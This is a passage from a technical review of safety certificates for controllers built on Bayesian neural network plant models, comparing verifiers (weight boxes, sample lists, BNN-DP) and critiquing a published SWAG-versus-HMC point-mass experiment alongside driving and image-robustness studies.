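where $n_w$ is the number of weights. The point-mass network has 554. With $h = 3$ each factor is 0.9973, which looks harmless, but the product is only 0.22. With $h = 4$ it is 0.97, and with $h = 2$ it is below $10^{-11}$.

With the half-width fixed at 0.03, a posterior whose weights all have a standard deviation of 0.01 has 22% of its mass in the box, and one with a standard deviation of 0.0075 has 97%. Reducing the standard deviation by a quarter therefore more than quadruples the mass that the verifier can count. This mass enters the certificate at every step, so even 97% reduces the certified probability to about 0.70 over ten steps, before any other loss.

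These figures assume the best possible centre. A box around a typical sample captures much less of the posterior mass, because some of the 554 weights will always be two or three standard deviations from their means. Around such a sample, a half-width of three standard deviations captures only about a billionth of the mass, four captures about 7%, and five about 80%. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio similarly point out that for a network of 1,000 weights, a central box of three standard deviations holds less than 8% of the mass. They add that drawing more boxes can't fix this, since the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights.

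Making the boxes larger helps only as long as they pass the check, and interval arithmetic makes this difficult. It has to allow for every weight being at its worst value at the same time. Suppose that all 50 hidden units output 0.5 and that the 50 output weights and the bias each have standard deviation $s$. The prediction then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{50\times 0.5^2 + 1} \approx 3.7\,s,$$

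because independent errors mostly cancel. A box with half-width $h$ (in the units of the weights) gives a range of $\pm h\,(50\times 0.5 + 1) = \pm 26\,h$, because worst cases add up. At four standard deviations per weight this is $\pm 104\,s$, or 28 standard deviations of the prediction. Uncertainty in the first layer would widen the range further.

If the prediction is centred in a corridor with a margin of 1 and there is no noise, the largest box that passes has a half-width of $1/26 \approx 0.038$. Consider two posteriors:

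- One gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.035. The box then reaches four standard deviations in every weight, and the verifier can count 97% of the mass.
- The other gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.25. The box reaches just over half a standard deviation in every weight, and its mass is practically zero.

The exact one-step probability is above 0.9999 in both cases, but the certificate is 0.97 for one and 0 for the other, only because of how the verifier searches.

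The rule for choosing the half-width can even reverse the effect. The 2020 algorithm sets the half-width to each weight's variance times a constant. If the constant gives a half-width of three standard deviations when the standard deviation is 0.01, it gives only 2.25 when the standard deviation is 0.0075, and the mass of a central box falls from 22% to about one in a million. Retuning the constant can fix this. The narrower posterior should then have the advantage, because the size of the largest acceptable box depends on the network and the task, and a narrower posterior has more of its mass inside that box.

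### What better searches recover

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio start with a small box and enlarge it until the check fails, so each box adapts to the network and the input. Their experiments on images of handwritten digits show how much a bound can depend on the search, even when the posterior stays the same. They compared three ways of choosing boxes, with the same number of bound calculations per image. For a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, the average certified probability was 26.0% with boxes of fixed size, 56.9% with boxes that grow equally in all directions, and 58.4% with boxes that grow further in directions that the gradient suggests are safe.

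Batten and colleagues also report that all six digit networks from the 2020 work had very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$. Weight boxes had therefore succeeded partly because these posteriors were easy to cover. To test wider posteriors, they trained two networks with standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$. The average bound for the smaller network was 58.6% with fixed boxes and 71.8% with gradient-guided ones. The two networks also differ from the others in size, and in some cases in the range of inputs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of posterior width.

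The authors also found an error in the 2020 method's published code that affected the computed bound, and they corrected it for their comparison. It is unclear whether the separate code for the closed-loop experiments contains the same error.

The network's depth also affects how loose the bound is. Wicker and colleagues certified shallower versions of the three-layer dynamics model, which fitted the data about equally well and led to learned policies that looked similar. At the original setting, the average bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two, and 0.621 for the three-layer model. Using more posterior samples raised the three-layer model's average to 0.867, above the one-layer model's original figure. A ranking of models or inference methods by certificate can therefore depend on how long the verifier ran.

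### Posteriors that are lists of samples

When the posterior is a list of samples from HMC, there is no formula for the mass of a box of weights. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets the half-width to zero. Each box then contains a single network and has that network's probability in the list, for example 1/500 for 500 equally weighted samples. Interval arithmetic still has to cover all the states in a cell and the ordinary range of the noise, but no longer a range of weights. The posterior factor in the certificate is the share of sampled networks that pass.

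This removes the loss from weight boxes. In the corridor example without noise, nearly every network sampled from the wide posterior would pass, and the one-step certificate would be close to the exact value instead of 0. However, the certificate is now a valid bound for a model that picks one of the 500 listed networks at random at each step. That model only approximates the distribution that HMC would reach after an infinitely long run.

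The difference can matter over a long horizon. Suppose that 0.5% of the exact posterior mass lies on weights that send the vehicle into an obstacle. A list of 500 independent samples has an 8% chance of including none of these weights, and it then gives a posterior factor of 1 at every step. The correct factor is 0.995, which compounds to 0.78 over 50 steps. Successive HMC samples resemble each other, so they are more likely to miss the bad weights than the same number of independent samples. The published settings for the point mass are 500 samples for two of the obstacle layouts and 250 for the zigzag course.

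Another option for HMC and for Gaussians with correlated weights, such as SWAG, is to keep boxes of positive width, estimate the variance of each weight from samples and compute the mass of the boxes by Monte Carlo, as Wicker and colleagues suggested in 2020. This brings back the loss from the boxes. It also replaces an exact mass with an estimate, so the result is a strict proof only if it allows for the sampling error. A box that holds a billionth of the mass would normally contain none of a million samples.

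Comparing a Gaussian posterior verified with boxes to an HMC posterior verified as a list of samples changes both the posterior and the verification method. The boxes put the Gaussian at a disadvantage, which shrinks as the Gaussian gets narrower. If the Gaussian still gets the higher certificate, its exact reach-avoid probability may exceed that of the HMC posterior by more than the difference between the certificates, although the two verifiers may also examine different numbers of samples.

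### Bounds that average over the weights

One can avoid weight boxes for Gaussian posteriors too. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, work backwards through the layers of the network, in much the same way as the reach-avoid recursion works backwards through time. If the outputs of one layer are known, the input to a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum with Gaussian weights, and is therefore Gaussian itself. Let its mean be $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\tau$. For a ReLU unit the average output has a closed form:

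$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,a)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\tau) + \tau\,\phi(\mu/\tau),$$

where $a$ is the unit's input and $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Adams and colleagues bound such functions from above and below by pieces of straight lines or planes, and pass these bounds back to the previous layer. Errors in independent weights can cancel in this calculation, whereas a box has to assume the worst combination.

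The BNN-DP paper compares its method with one by Berrada and colleagues, which requires weights with a bounded range, so the paper cuts off each Gaussian at three or five standard deviations for that method. On data from the dynamics of a robot arm, it computes upper and lower bounds on the network's average output over a small region of inputs. With one hidden layer of 512 units, the bounds were 0.041 apart on average for BNN-DP and 6.0 apart for the other method with the cut at three standard deviations. With two layers of 256 units and a smaller region, the distances were 0.97 and 2,716. The spread of the posterior had little effect on BNN-DP's bounds in networks with one hidden layer but strongly affected the other method's. BNN-DP's bounds also get looser in deeper networks, and with three layers of 256 units they were 69 apart.

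Adams and colleagues point out that cutting off the Gaussians at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior mass in a network with two hidden layers of 48 units. A bound that covers only this part is not valid for $q$ and can be too optimistic.

BNN-DP can't replace the boxes in the closed-loop verifier as it stands, because it bounds the average output, which doesn't determine the reach-avoid probability. The two corridor models have the same average output, but their reach-avoid probabilities are 0.63 and 0.999. The underlying theorem covers any integrable function of the output, so one could try using the next time step's value function, averaged over the noise. The paper's experiments cover regression and classification, and this extension would need new bounds for a function with many jumps and edges.

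| Verifier | Posteriors it accepts | Quantity it bounds | Effect of a wider posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight boxes (Wicker and colleagues) | Gaussian with independent weights, exactly; other densities by numerical or Monte Carlo integration | Posterior mass of weights that meet the specification | Much looser |
| Boxes of zero width (Wicker and colleagues) | Lists of sampled networks, as from HMC | Share of the list that meets the specification | No loss from boxes |
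| Growing boxes (Batten and colleagues) | Any distribution; the gradient-guided version needs a continuous one | Posterior mass of weights that meet the specification | Looser, but the box size adapts |
| Berrada and colleagues | Distributions with bounded range, including truncated Gaussians | Average output | Much looser |
| BNN-DP (Adams and colleagues) | Gaussian with independence between units; in principle also finite lists from HMC or dropout | Average output | Little effect with one hidden layer |

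None of these methods handles every posterior equally well. A full Laplace approximation, for example, has correlations across the whole network, so the exact product formula doesn't apply to it and BNN-DP would have to divide up the weight space. An engineer may end up using independent Gaussian weights only because the verifier supports them.

### When the policy is optimised against q

So far the policy has stayed the same. In practice, engineers use the learned model to find a policy, so a different posterior also leads to different behaviour. This tends to increase the effect of errors in the posterior, because the optimiser searches for actions that look good under $q$, and an action can look good because of an error in $q$.

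Suppose there are two routes to the goal. The data cover the longer one well, and both $q$ and the exact posterior give it a success probability of 0.9. The shorter one crosses a gap between two explored regions. The exact posterior is wide in the gap and gives this route a success probability of 0.6. A mean-field posterior may be confident there, for the reasons that Foong and colleagues identified, and give 0.97. An engineer who compares the two posteriors on a policy that takes the long route will find no difference. But if the engineer optimises the policy against $q$, it takes the short route. The reach-avoid probability under $q$ then rises from 0.9 to 0.97, while under the exact posterior it falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

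Optimising the policy changes which states it visits, favouring those where $d(x)$ in the bound on $|P_q - P_p|$ is large and the error raises the certified probability. Errors that lower the certified probability do less damage to the certificate's validity. If $q$ is too uncertain about a region, the optimised policy avoids it and may miss a good route, but this doesn't make the certified probability too high.

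This selection effect can occur even without a gap in the data. Suppose an optimiser compares 100 actions that each succeed with probability 0.8, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.925 on average, although the chosen action is no better than the others. Neighbouring actions share much of their error in a real model, so the inflation would be smaller. But the recursion uses the inflated values from one step as targets for the step before, and the policy then steers towards the states where the inflation is largest.

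Wicker and colleagues optimised policies for the certificate in 2021. In the 2023 version for the point mass, their algorithm tries 100 actions in each cell and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. This objective favours certainty, because a narrow predictive distribution usually raises the probability of landing in a good cell and a narrow posterior over weights tightens the bound. This is useful when the posterior is good, since it steers the policy towards regions that the data describe well. But the optimiser cannot distinguish justified certainty from the unjustified certainty of an overconfident posterior.

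More data can correct such errors if the learner tries the new policy on the plant. The point-mass model went through 10 to 25 rounds of this during learning. If the policy had taken a bad shortcut in one round, the next model would have been fitted to data that included it. But the optimisation for the certificate comes after learning, and Wicker and colleagues note that it changes only the policy, not the BNN. The final policy can therefore enter states that earlier policies never reached, and the BNN is not refitted afterwards. Wicker and colleagues also observe that some of the optimised actions look less sensible where the learner didn't explore fully.

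The average certified lower bound rose from 0.189 to 0.710 on the zigzag course and from 0.192 to 0.597 on the layout with three obstacles. The share of successful simulated trajectories also rose, from 0.815 to 1.00 and from 0.805 to 0.94 respectively. If these trajectories ran on the plant's simulator, the optimisation improved the real behaviour and did not just exploit errors in the model. The paper is unclear on this point, since the main text describes the plotted trajectories as runs on the BNN, while a caption places those of the optimised policies in the real environment. The point mass also follows a linear law, which makes it an easy case for confident extrapolation.

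The theorem holds for any policy, however the engineer found it, but optimisation changes the likely sign of the inference gap $P_p - P_q$. Although the gap could be positive or negative for a policy chosen without reference to $q$, we should expect it to be negative for one that maximises the certificate under $q$, and more negative the more freedom the optimiser has.

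## What happened when one control task was certified under two inference methods?

In 2023 Wicker and colleagues tested how much the inference method matters by learning one model of the point mass with HMC and another with a method they call variational inference, then running their verifier on both. The task used the layout with a single obstacle directly between the start and the goal. Their 2024 journal version contains the same figures, so the two publications report one experiment.

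They certified two policies for each model, a learned policy and a synthesised one. The learned policy came from the rounds of data collection. They then computed the synthesised policy by choosing the action with the highest certified value in each cell.

| Policy | Inference method | Average certificate | Coverage | Average over certified cells | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | "Variational" | 0.399 | 0.696 | 0.57 | 0.832 |
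| Learned | HMC | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 | 0.789 |
| Synthesised | "Variational" | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Synthesised | HMC | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The average certificate is the mean over all cells of the state space, and coverage is the share of cells with a certificate above zero. The paper doesn't report the average over certified cells alone, but it equals the average certificate divided by the coverage.

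With the learned policies, the average certificate was 1.88 times as high under the variational posterior as under HMC. Most of the difference came from higher values in the certified cells (1.73 times as high), and little came from additional certified cells (1.09 times as many). With the synthesised policies, the average certificate was slightly higher under HMC, although the variational model still had better coverage and simulated success.

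Wicker and colleagues also describe the variational model's epistemic uncertainty as 5 to 10 times lower than the HMC model's. They measure it as a variance, so the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 2.2 to 3.2. In the corridor example, halving the standard deviation was enough to raise the ten-step probability from 0.63 to 0.999, so an effect of 1.88 is not surprising.

Their explanation is that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, which makes its bound "tighter", while HMC represents the plant more conservatively. But "tighter" could mean that the certificate is closer to the model's exact reach-avoid probability, or just that it is higher. We can't tell which from the published figures, because the average certificate covers every cell, while the plotted trajectories of the learned policies all begin at the task's initial state. The paper doesn't give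 starting states for the 500 trajectories used to compute the success rates. Without simulations from the certified cells, we don't know how much of the 0.187 difference comes from the model's reach-avoid probability and how much from the verifier.

The success rates don't explain the difference either. With 500 trajectories each, the gap between 0.832 and 0.789 has a standard error of about 0.025, so it could easily be chance. (No whole number of successes out of 500 gives 0.789, so the actual number of trajectories was probably different, or the figure is an average of several rates.)

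### The "variational" posterior came from SWAG

The main text describes variational inference in the usual way, but according to the appendix, Wicker and colleagues fitted the variational posterior with SWAG. The experiment therefore compares SWAG with HMC and provides no evidence about Bayes by Backprop, VOGN or IVON. Their 2021 paper used VOGN but had no HMC model to compare it with.

SWAG's width depends on the optimiser's settings. In the idealised calculation, the variance is proportional to the learning rate. The appendix gives a learning rate of 0.025 and "a decay of 0.1". If this means that the learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value before the averaging began, the calculation predicts a variance ten times smaller than without the decay. This tenfold reduction would be as large as the entire reported difference in uncertainty.

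The two methods also didn't approximate the same posterior. HMC used a Gaussian prior with twice the variance given by the Glorot rule, a common recipe for choosing the size of initial weights. SWAG had no prior over the weights. Where data are scarce, an HMC posterior stays close to the prior and gives varied predictions, whereas SWAG has only the variation that the optimiser produced. The average certificate includes these regions because it covers the whole state space, not just the part that the policy visits.

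The width of the HMC posterior also depends on the assumed noise. Where the data dominate the prior, the posterior variance of the weights is roughly proportional to the noise variance in the likelihood. Raising the assumed noise standard deviation by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 would widen the posterior by about as much as the two models differ, without any change in the inference method. The appendix describes the likelihood only as a mean squared error loss and doesn't give a noise variance.

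### A short HMC run as the reference

For this task, Wicker and colleagues ran HMC with 10 leapfrog steps per sample, discarding 25 burn-in samples and keeping 500. This took about 5,250 gradient evaluations, compared with 5 million in the reference runs by Yao and colleagues, who used a smaller network.

A short chain may be long enough, since the number of steps needed depends on the shape of the posterior. But the paper reports no convergence checks, such as whether several chains from different starting points agree. We also can't tell which way an error would go. The posterior would look too narrow if the chain had barely moved and returned similar networks, or too wide if it still contained networks from before it reached a good fit.

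If the HMC posterior is too narrow, the true effect of SWAG's overconfidence is larger than 1.88, and if it is too wide, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from error in the HMC reference. The comparison is good evidence that these two distributions lead to different certificates, but much weaker evidence about how far either certificate is from the one the exact posterior would give.

### Different policies, data and verification

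The two models also learned from different data. The appendix lists 15 rounds of 20 trajectories with at most 25 steps each, or up to 7,500 transitions in addition to the initial random ones. In each round, each inference method produced its own policy, which determined the transitions the next model learned from, so the two models ended up differing in data and policy as well as inference method.

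Some of the difference between 0.399 and 0.212 could come from the policy alone. A policy that happens to keep slightly further from the obstacle gets a higher certificate under any reasonable posterior. Because the certificate is a product over many steps, a small advantage at each step can produce a large difference overall. For a cell ten steps from the goal, an advantage of 6.5% per step is enough to produce the observed factor of 1.88.

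The learned policies start from random actions, so two runs with the same inference method would also give different results. Wicker and colleagues report only one result per method, so their results don't show how much runs vary. A difference of 0.187 between two single runs would be weak evidence of an effect of inference if the average certificate typically varied by 0.1 from one HMC run to the next, but strong evidence that the two complete procedures differ if it varied by 0.01.

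The verifier probably also treated the two posteriors differently, using weight boxes for SWAG's Gaussian but not for HMC's list of samples. If so, SWAG's certificate was higher despite the loss from the boxes. Wicker and colleagues don't report the box width used for these results, so we can't estimate the size of that loss.

The direction of the result is still plausible, because SWAG's posterior was narrower and narrow posteriors usually raise the certificate of a decent policy. But the factor of 1.88 compares two complete learning and verification procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing $p$ by $q$.

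### Why did the difference disappear after synthesis?

Synthesis multiplied the average certificate by 3.7 for HMC and 1.9 for SWAG. Wicker and colleagues conclude that synthesis reduces the gap between the methods while still accounting for HMC's higher uncertainty.

This is to be expected because the learned policies were trained with a reward for approaching the goal and a penalty for being close to obstacles, so they could accept thin safety margins. A wide posterior lowers the probability of staying safe more when the margin is thin. In the corridor example, the narrow model's ten-step probability was more than four times the wide model's when the prediction was halfway to the wall, but only 1.6 times as high when it was in the centre. The choice of inference method therefore matters less for a policy that stays farther from obstacles.

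This explains a smaller gap but not a reversal. The reversal is also surprising because an optimiser would be expected to gain most from an overconfident model, although certificates cannot exceed 1, which limits how much an already high one can increase.

The published average for the synthesised policies under HMC, about 0.98 over certified cells, also seems too high. The verifier's noise factor is $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$ per step, so no cell outside the goal can have a certificate above 0.961. To reach the published average, more than a third of the certified cells would have to lie inside the goal and all the others would have to be one step away from it, which is hard to believe for a task with an obstacle in front of the goal.

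The synthesis algorithm may explain this. As printed, it scores an action by taking the worst-case value for each of 250 sampled networks and averaging these values. The score doesn't include the noise factor. If the table reports these scores rather than results from a separate run of the verifier, its figures for synthesised policies are estimates, not proven bounds.

Such scores would also favour the wider posterior. Suppose that 90% of the sampled networks lead to a cell with value 1 and the rest to a cell with value 0. The score then has a standard error of about 0.019. With 100 equally good actions to choose from, the highest score would be nearly 0.05 too high on average. The overestimate is smaller for a narrow posterior because its sampled networks mostly agree. This difference could turn a small advantage for SWAG into a small advantage for HMC. Whether it did depends on how Wicker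 and colleagues produced the table, so the comparison of 0.762 with 0.789 deserves less weight than the one for the learned policies.

### Did any certificate fail on the plant?

The experiment does not show that any certificate was false for the plant. Simulated success exceeds the average certificate in all four rows of the table, but a certificate could still be far too high in one cell if it is too low in many others. It is also unclear, as with the paper's other simulations, whether the trajectories ran on the BNN or on the plant.

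The equations of motion, as printed, contain no noise, and the policy is deterministic, so all trajectories of the plant from the same starting state are identical and the success rate from that state is either 0 or 1. A rate of 0.94 is possible only if the trajectories began in different states, if the simulator added noise that the equations leave out, or if the trajectories ran on the BNN, in which case the table contains no information about the plant.

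If the plant really is deterministic, one could easily check for false certificates by running the known law from many points in each cell and looking for points that have a positive certificate but from which the policy fails. Any such point would be a violation, however small the certificate. A million starting points would need at most 50 million steps of a simple linear system, which would take negligible time compared with the six hours that certification takes.

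Such a test might well favour SWAG. "Overconfident" here means less uncertain than the HMC model, not less uncertain than errors on the plant would justify. The law is linear, and several thousand transitions should determine it well wherever the policy has been. If the policy succeeds from nearly every certified cell, the true value there is 1, and a certificate of 0.57 is closer to it than one of 0.33. The narrower posterior could therefore describe this plant more accurately in most cells, even if it is a worse approximation of the exact posterior.

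The danger is in the remaining cells, where the learner had little data but SWAG still gave low uncertainty. The published averages don't separate these from the rest. Wicker and colleagues name some places the BNN hardly explored, such as the area around the lower obstacles on the zigzag course, but they compared inference methods only on the layout with one obstacle.

### Training the same model for longer

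Wicker and colleagues also trained the variational model for 10, 50, 250 or 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) and compared its predictions over ten steps with the true trajectory. After 10 epochs the predictions were far off. After 50 they were much better, but the errors still accumulated considerably over the ten steps. After 250 and 1,500 epochs the predictions approached the true trajectory.

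The synthesised policies and their certificates improved along with the fit. The paper reports these results only as plots, so there are no averages to compare with 0.399 and 0.212. Still, the experiment shows that naming the inference method isn't enough to identify a certificate, because stopping training early will give a different certified number with the same method.

These results mostly concern the mean prediction. An undertrained model mispredicts where the point mass goes, so the policy computed from it chooses poor actions. In this task, a poor fit led to lower certificates, which is the safe direction. In other tasks it could raise them, because a model with a biased mean can also predict that the plant clears an obstacle that it actually hits.

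With SWAG, the number of epochs may also change the width of the posterior. A longer run gives the optimiser more time to spread out along flat directions, while a falling learning rate reduces its movement. Wicker and colleagues don't report the uncertainty at each stage, so we can't separate the effects of a better mean and a narrower posterior. One could separate them by holding the mean at its value after 1,500 epochs and rescaling only the covariance.

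### How large is the effect next to a change in the verifier?

For comparison, in the experiment on network depth, the average certificate of the three-layer model rose from 0.621 to 0.867 when Wicker and colleagues verified it again with more posterior samples.

The certificate rose from 0 to above 0.6 in many cells. The model and the policy were the same, so the whole increase of 0.246 came from the verifier. That increase is larger than the 0.187 difference between SWAG and HMC in absolute terms, but smaller as a ratio (1.40 against 1.88).

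The absolute values aren't comparable, because the depth experiment covers only the first half of the state space and uses layers of 12 units instead of 50. But the increase shows that verifier settings alone can change an average certificate by about as much as switching the inference method did.

Wicker and colleagues (2021) observed something similar for a simulated car with 25 state dimensions. The certified probability for a single step rose when they drew more samples from the posterior and when they widened the weight boxes. They warn that widening them too much makes the bound worse again.

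Using the same settings for both posteriors doesn't remove this problem. With a Gaussian, every additional weight box can add some mass, so the certificate may keep rising long after the first few hundred samples. The certificate for a list of 500 networks can't rise any further once the verifier has checked all 500. A comparison at a single setting therefore reflects how far each calculation has progressed, as well as the difference between the posteriors.

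### A comparison that would isolate the inference method

A clean comparison would start with one fixed set of transitions and fit every posterior to it, with the same network, prior and noise variance. It would include proper mean-field variational inference, because SWAG can't take the prior into account. The policies should be fixed before the comparison begins. It would be natural to certify the policy learned with each model under both posteriors, which gives four certificates:

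| | Certified under SWAG | Certified under HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learned with SWAG | A | B |
| Policy learned with HMC | C | D |

The published figures of 0.399 and 0.212 correspond to A and D, except that each model also had its own data. The difference between A and B, or between C and D, would measure the effect of the posterior with the policy held fixed, and the difference between A and C would measure the effect of the policy. If A exceeds B by much more than C exceeds D, the policy learned with SWAG probably benefits from that model's errors. A policy computed from the point mass's known equations would be a useful addition because neither posterior influenced it.

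To treat the posteriors equally, one could draw the same number of networks from each and verify both as lists, with no weight boxes. If the true share of passing networks is 0.99, a list of 500 independent samples estimates it with a standard error of about 0.0045. Because the same list is used at every step, the error grows to about 4% over ten steps, or about 1.4% with 5,000 samples. HMC needs more samples for the same accuracy because its successive samples are correlated. Running the box version for the Gaussian as well would show how much the boxes weaken the certificate.

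Each certificate also needs simulations on both the model and the plant, from the same starting states. The model runs estimate $P_q$, which shows how much of any difference between certificates comes from the model's probability and how much from the verification gap. The other runs test whether the certificate holds on the plant. Distinguishing success rates of 0.83 and 0.79 by two standard errors takes about 660 trajectories each, somewhat more than the published number.

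The HMC reference should consist of several long chains from different starting points. The chains should produce certificates that agree, even if their weights differ. If the certificates from two chains are as far apart as those from HMC and SWAG, the reference is too poor to use for judging either method.

The whole procedure needs repeating with new data and new random starts to compare the effect of the inference method with the ordinary variation between runs. At the published speed of six hours per certificate, the four certificates above would take a day, and ten repetitions would take ten days. Verifying 5,000 networks in every cell would take longer. Wicker and colleagues link to public code for their experiments, which could be a starting point.

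The point mass is a poor choice for finding dangerous certificates because its dynamics are linear. A better plant would behave differently in a region the data leave out. The engineer could then vary the width of the gap in the data and record the width at which the certificates under each posterior stop holding.

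## What do comparisons of inference methods show in driving, classification and policy learning?

The point-mass experiment compared only SWAG and HMC. Other studies compare dropout, variational inference and HMC, and one compares five methods, but in most of them the BNN is a controller or a classifier, not a model of the plant. When a BNN steers a car in a simulator, a poor posterior may make the car drive badly, but the experimenter counts the failures in the simulator, so the measured safety is correct for that simulator even if the posterior is poor. A certificate on a plant model has no such independent check, because the posterior also defines the process whose safety the verifier bounds.

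### Steering a simulated car

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) compares dropout, mean-field variational inference and HMC in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The BNN is the controller, which takes a greyscale camera image of 64 by 48 pixels and chooses one of several steering-angle intervals. It learned from recordings of manual driving and of CARLA's autopilot, so it imitates a driver rather than predicting where the car will go.

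The study defines probabilistic safety as the probability that the car stays in a safe set $X$ at every step up to the time limit $N$:

$$\eta_1 = \Pr\left[\omega(k) \in X \text{ for all } k \le N \;\middle|\; \pi\right],$$

where $\omega(k)$ is the state at step $k$ and $\pi$ is the policy. There is no goal region, so a car that never moves counts as safe. This makes it a weaker requirement than reach-avoid.

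To estimate $\eta_1$, one drives $n$ independent runs and takes the share of safe ones, $\hat\eta_1$. Each run is a coin toss with unknown bias, and a Chernoff bound limits how far the observed share is likely to stray from it:

$$\Pr\left[|\hat\eta_1 - \eta_1| > \theta\right] \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

The right side is below a chosen error probability $\gamma$ if

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

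Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes 18,445. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of weights or state dimensions, which is a major advantage over weight boxes. But the result can be wrong with probability $\gamma$, and the method requires a trusted simulator of the plant.

### Three posteriors on a roundabout

In the roundabout test, the car starts about 10 metres from the entrance and must take the first exit without crossing the safety boundaries. All training data came from clear weather at noon, but the test also included dimmer afternoon light and rain. Michelmore and colleagues give an error margin of 0.05 for their overall estimates.

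| Inference method | Estimated probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Variational inference, all weathers | 0.91 |
| HMC, all weathers | 0.766 |
| Dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Dropout, with rain | 0.58 |

The difference between variational inference and HMC is 0.14, more than the two error margins combined, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, did slightly better than HMC in the afternoon and failed badly in the rain. Its two overall figures are consistent with success rates of 1.00, 0.74 and 0 in three equally weighted weathers, though this breakdown is a guess from the arithmetic. The ranking depends heavily on the test conditions, since an engineer who tested only in clear weather would have chosen dropout.

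HMC should be the closest of the three to the exact posterior, yet the car using it left the road more often than the car using variational inference. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to HMC's wide variance. It isn't obvious why variance would have this effect, because their policy picks the steering interval with the highest average probability and otherwise ignores how much the sampled networks disagree. They don't average the steering angles because, if half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average angle leads into it. A wide posterior can still affect steering by changing which interval has the highest average probability, or by making the choice noisy if the controller estimates that average from a limited number of networks.

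The three models differ in more than their inference method. The variational model reuses the fixed early layers of the trained dropout network and puts distributions only on four fully connected layers after them, while the dropout model drops units in three layers. None of the models therefore represents uncertainty about the image processing itself. The variational model scored 0.91 on features from the dropout network, so those features presumably contained enough information for driving in most conditions, and dropout's failure in the rain probably arose in the last few layers.

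Michelmore and colleagues use the spread of the posterior more effectively in a warning system. For each image, they estimate the posterior probability of networks that steer close to the chosen angle. If this probability falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator. Below 0.6, it brakes and prompts the operator to take over. They tested this with the variational controller and a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. The estimated safety rose from 0.00 to 0.90 in unfamiliar conditions, and was 1.00 in the training conditions without any stops.

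These thresholds are probabilities under $q$, so the same thresholds would trigger more warnings with a wider posterior and fewer with a narrower one. Michelmore and colleagues chose them after observing how the uncertainty behaved in simulated runs, and an engineer who changes the inference method would have to do this again.

### The posterior mass of robust classifiers

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used the same three inference methods for image classifiers. They estimated the probability that a network drawn from the posterior changes its output by more than a set tolerance when an input moves within a small region. One minus this probability is the posterior mass on networks whose output stays within the tolerance over the whole region. The closed-loop certificate uses the same kind of quantity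 as its posterior factor at each step, so their study is the closest thing to a three-way comparison of that factor.

They estimate this probability by sampling, whereas the closed-loop verifier uses boxes. They draw a network from the posterior, use a verifier for ordinary networks to find the smallest and largest outputs over the region, and record whether the network passes. With an error margin and an error probability of 0.075 each, the Chernoff bound requires 292 networks. Checking each network is slow, so they stop earlier when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, where Massart's sharper bound requires fewer networks. It requires 171 if the confidence interval lies entirely below 0.1 and 181 if it lies entirely above 0.9. Checking one image takes about two minutes on average.

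For a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens, the posteriors from HMC, variational inference and dropout had similar accuracy but clearly different robustness profiles. As the region grew or the tolerance shrank, the probability of robustness fell smoothly under HMC and somewhat less smoothly under variational inference. Under dropout it dropped almost directly from 1 to 0, as it would for a single network. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty here.

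The width of the network may be part of the reason. If a network simply adds up equal weights, the standard deviation of its output under dropout, as a fraction of the mean, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units. With 512 units and the dropout rate of 0.5 used for the digits, this fraction is 4.4%, so nearly all the sampled networks pass or fail together.

The smoothness under HMC could instead arise because the chain had not yet found a good fit. Such a chain will contain networks that make low-confidence predictions and disagree with each other. Cardelli and colleagues ran HMC with five leapfrog steps per sample, and their fully connected digit network reached an accuracy of only about 87%. The traffic-sign classifier had about 4.3 million weights, so its chain is even less likely to have mixed well.

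When they attacked the images instead, using all ten digits and 50 test images, the estimated probabilities for dropout again clustered near 0 and 1, while those for HMC stayed closer to the middle. Dropout was robust to weak attacks but lost its advantage against strong ones. On two classes of traffic signs, HMC was the most robust in every test but sometimes the least accurate. The paper only plots these probabilities, so the differences are hard to quantify.

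An error of 0.075 is acceptable for a single image but too large for a closed loop. If the estimated posterior factor is 0.95 at each of ten steps, the product is 0.60. With that error, each factor could be between 0.875 and 1, so the product could be between 0.26 and 1. Estimating the product to within about 0.075 would take roughly 11,500 networks per step by the same bound, and more to allow for ten separate chances of error.

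### Five methods that all scored zero

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the most methods of any of these studies. They trained image classifiers with SWAG, VOGN, Bayes by Backprop, HMC and NoisyAdam, another natural-gradient variational method. For each method, they computed certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier provably labels correctly under any change that alters each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

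With ordinary training on handwritten digits, the certified accuracy was zero for all five methods. The classifiers were similarly accurate but differed markedly in how well they withstood a standard attack, which repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and the certificate gives a lower one, and the gap between them was so large that the certificate couldn't distinguish the methods. Two certificates for a plant model can likewise both be zero whether or not the posteriors differ.

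Wicker and colleagues got useful bounds by changing the training objective. For each weight vector they mix the usual probability of the correct label with a lower bound on that probability over all allowed changes to the image:

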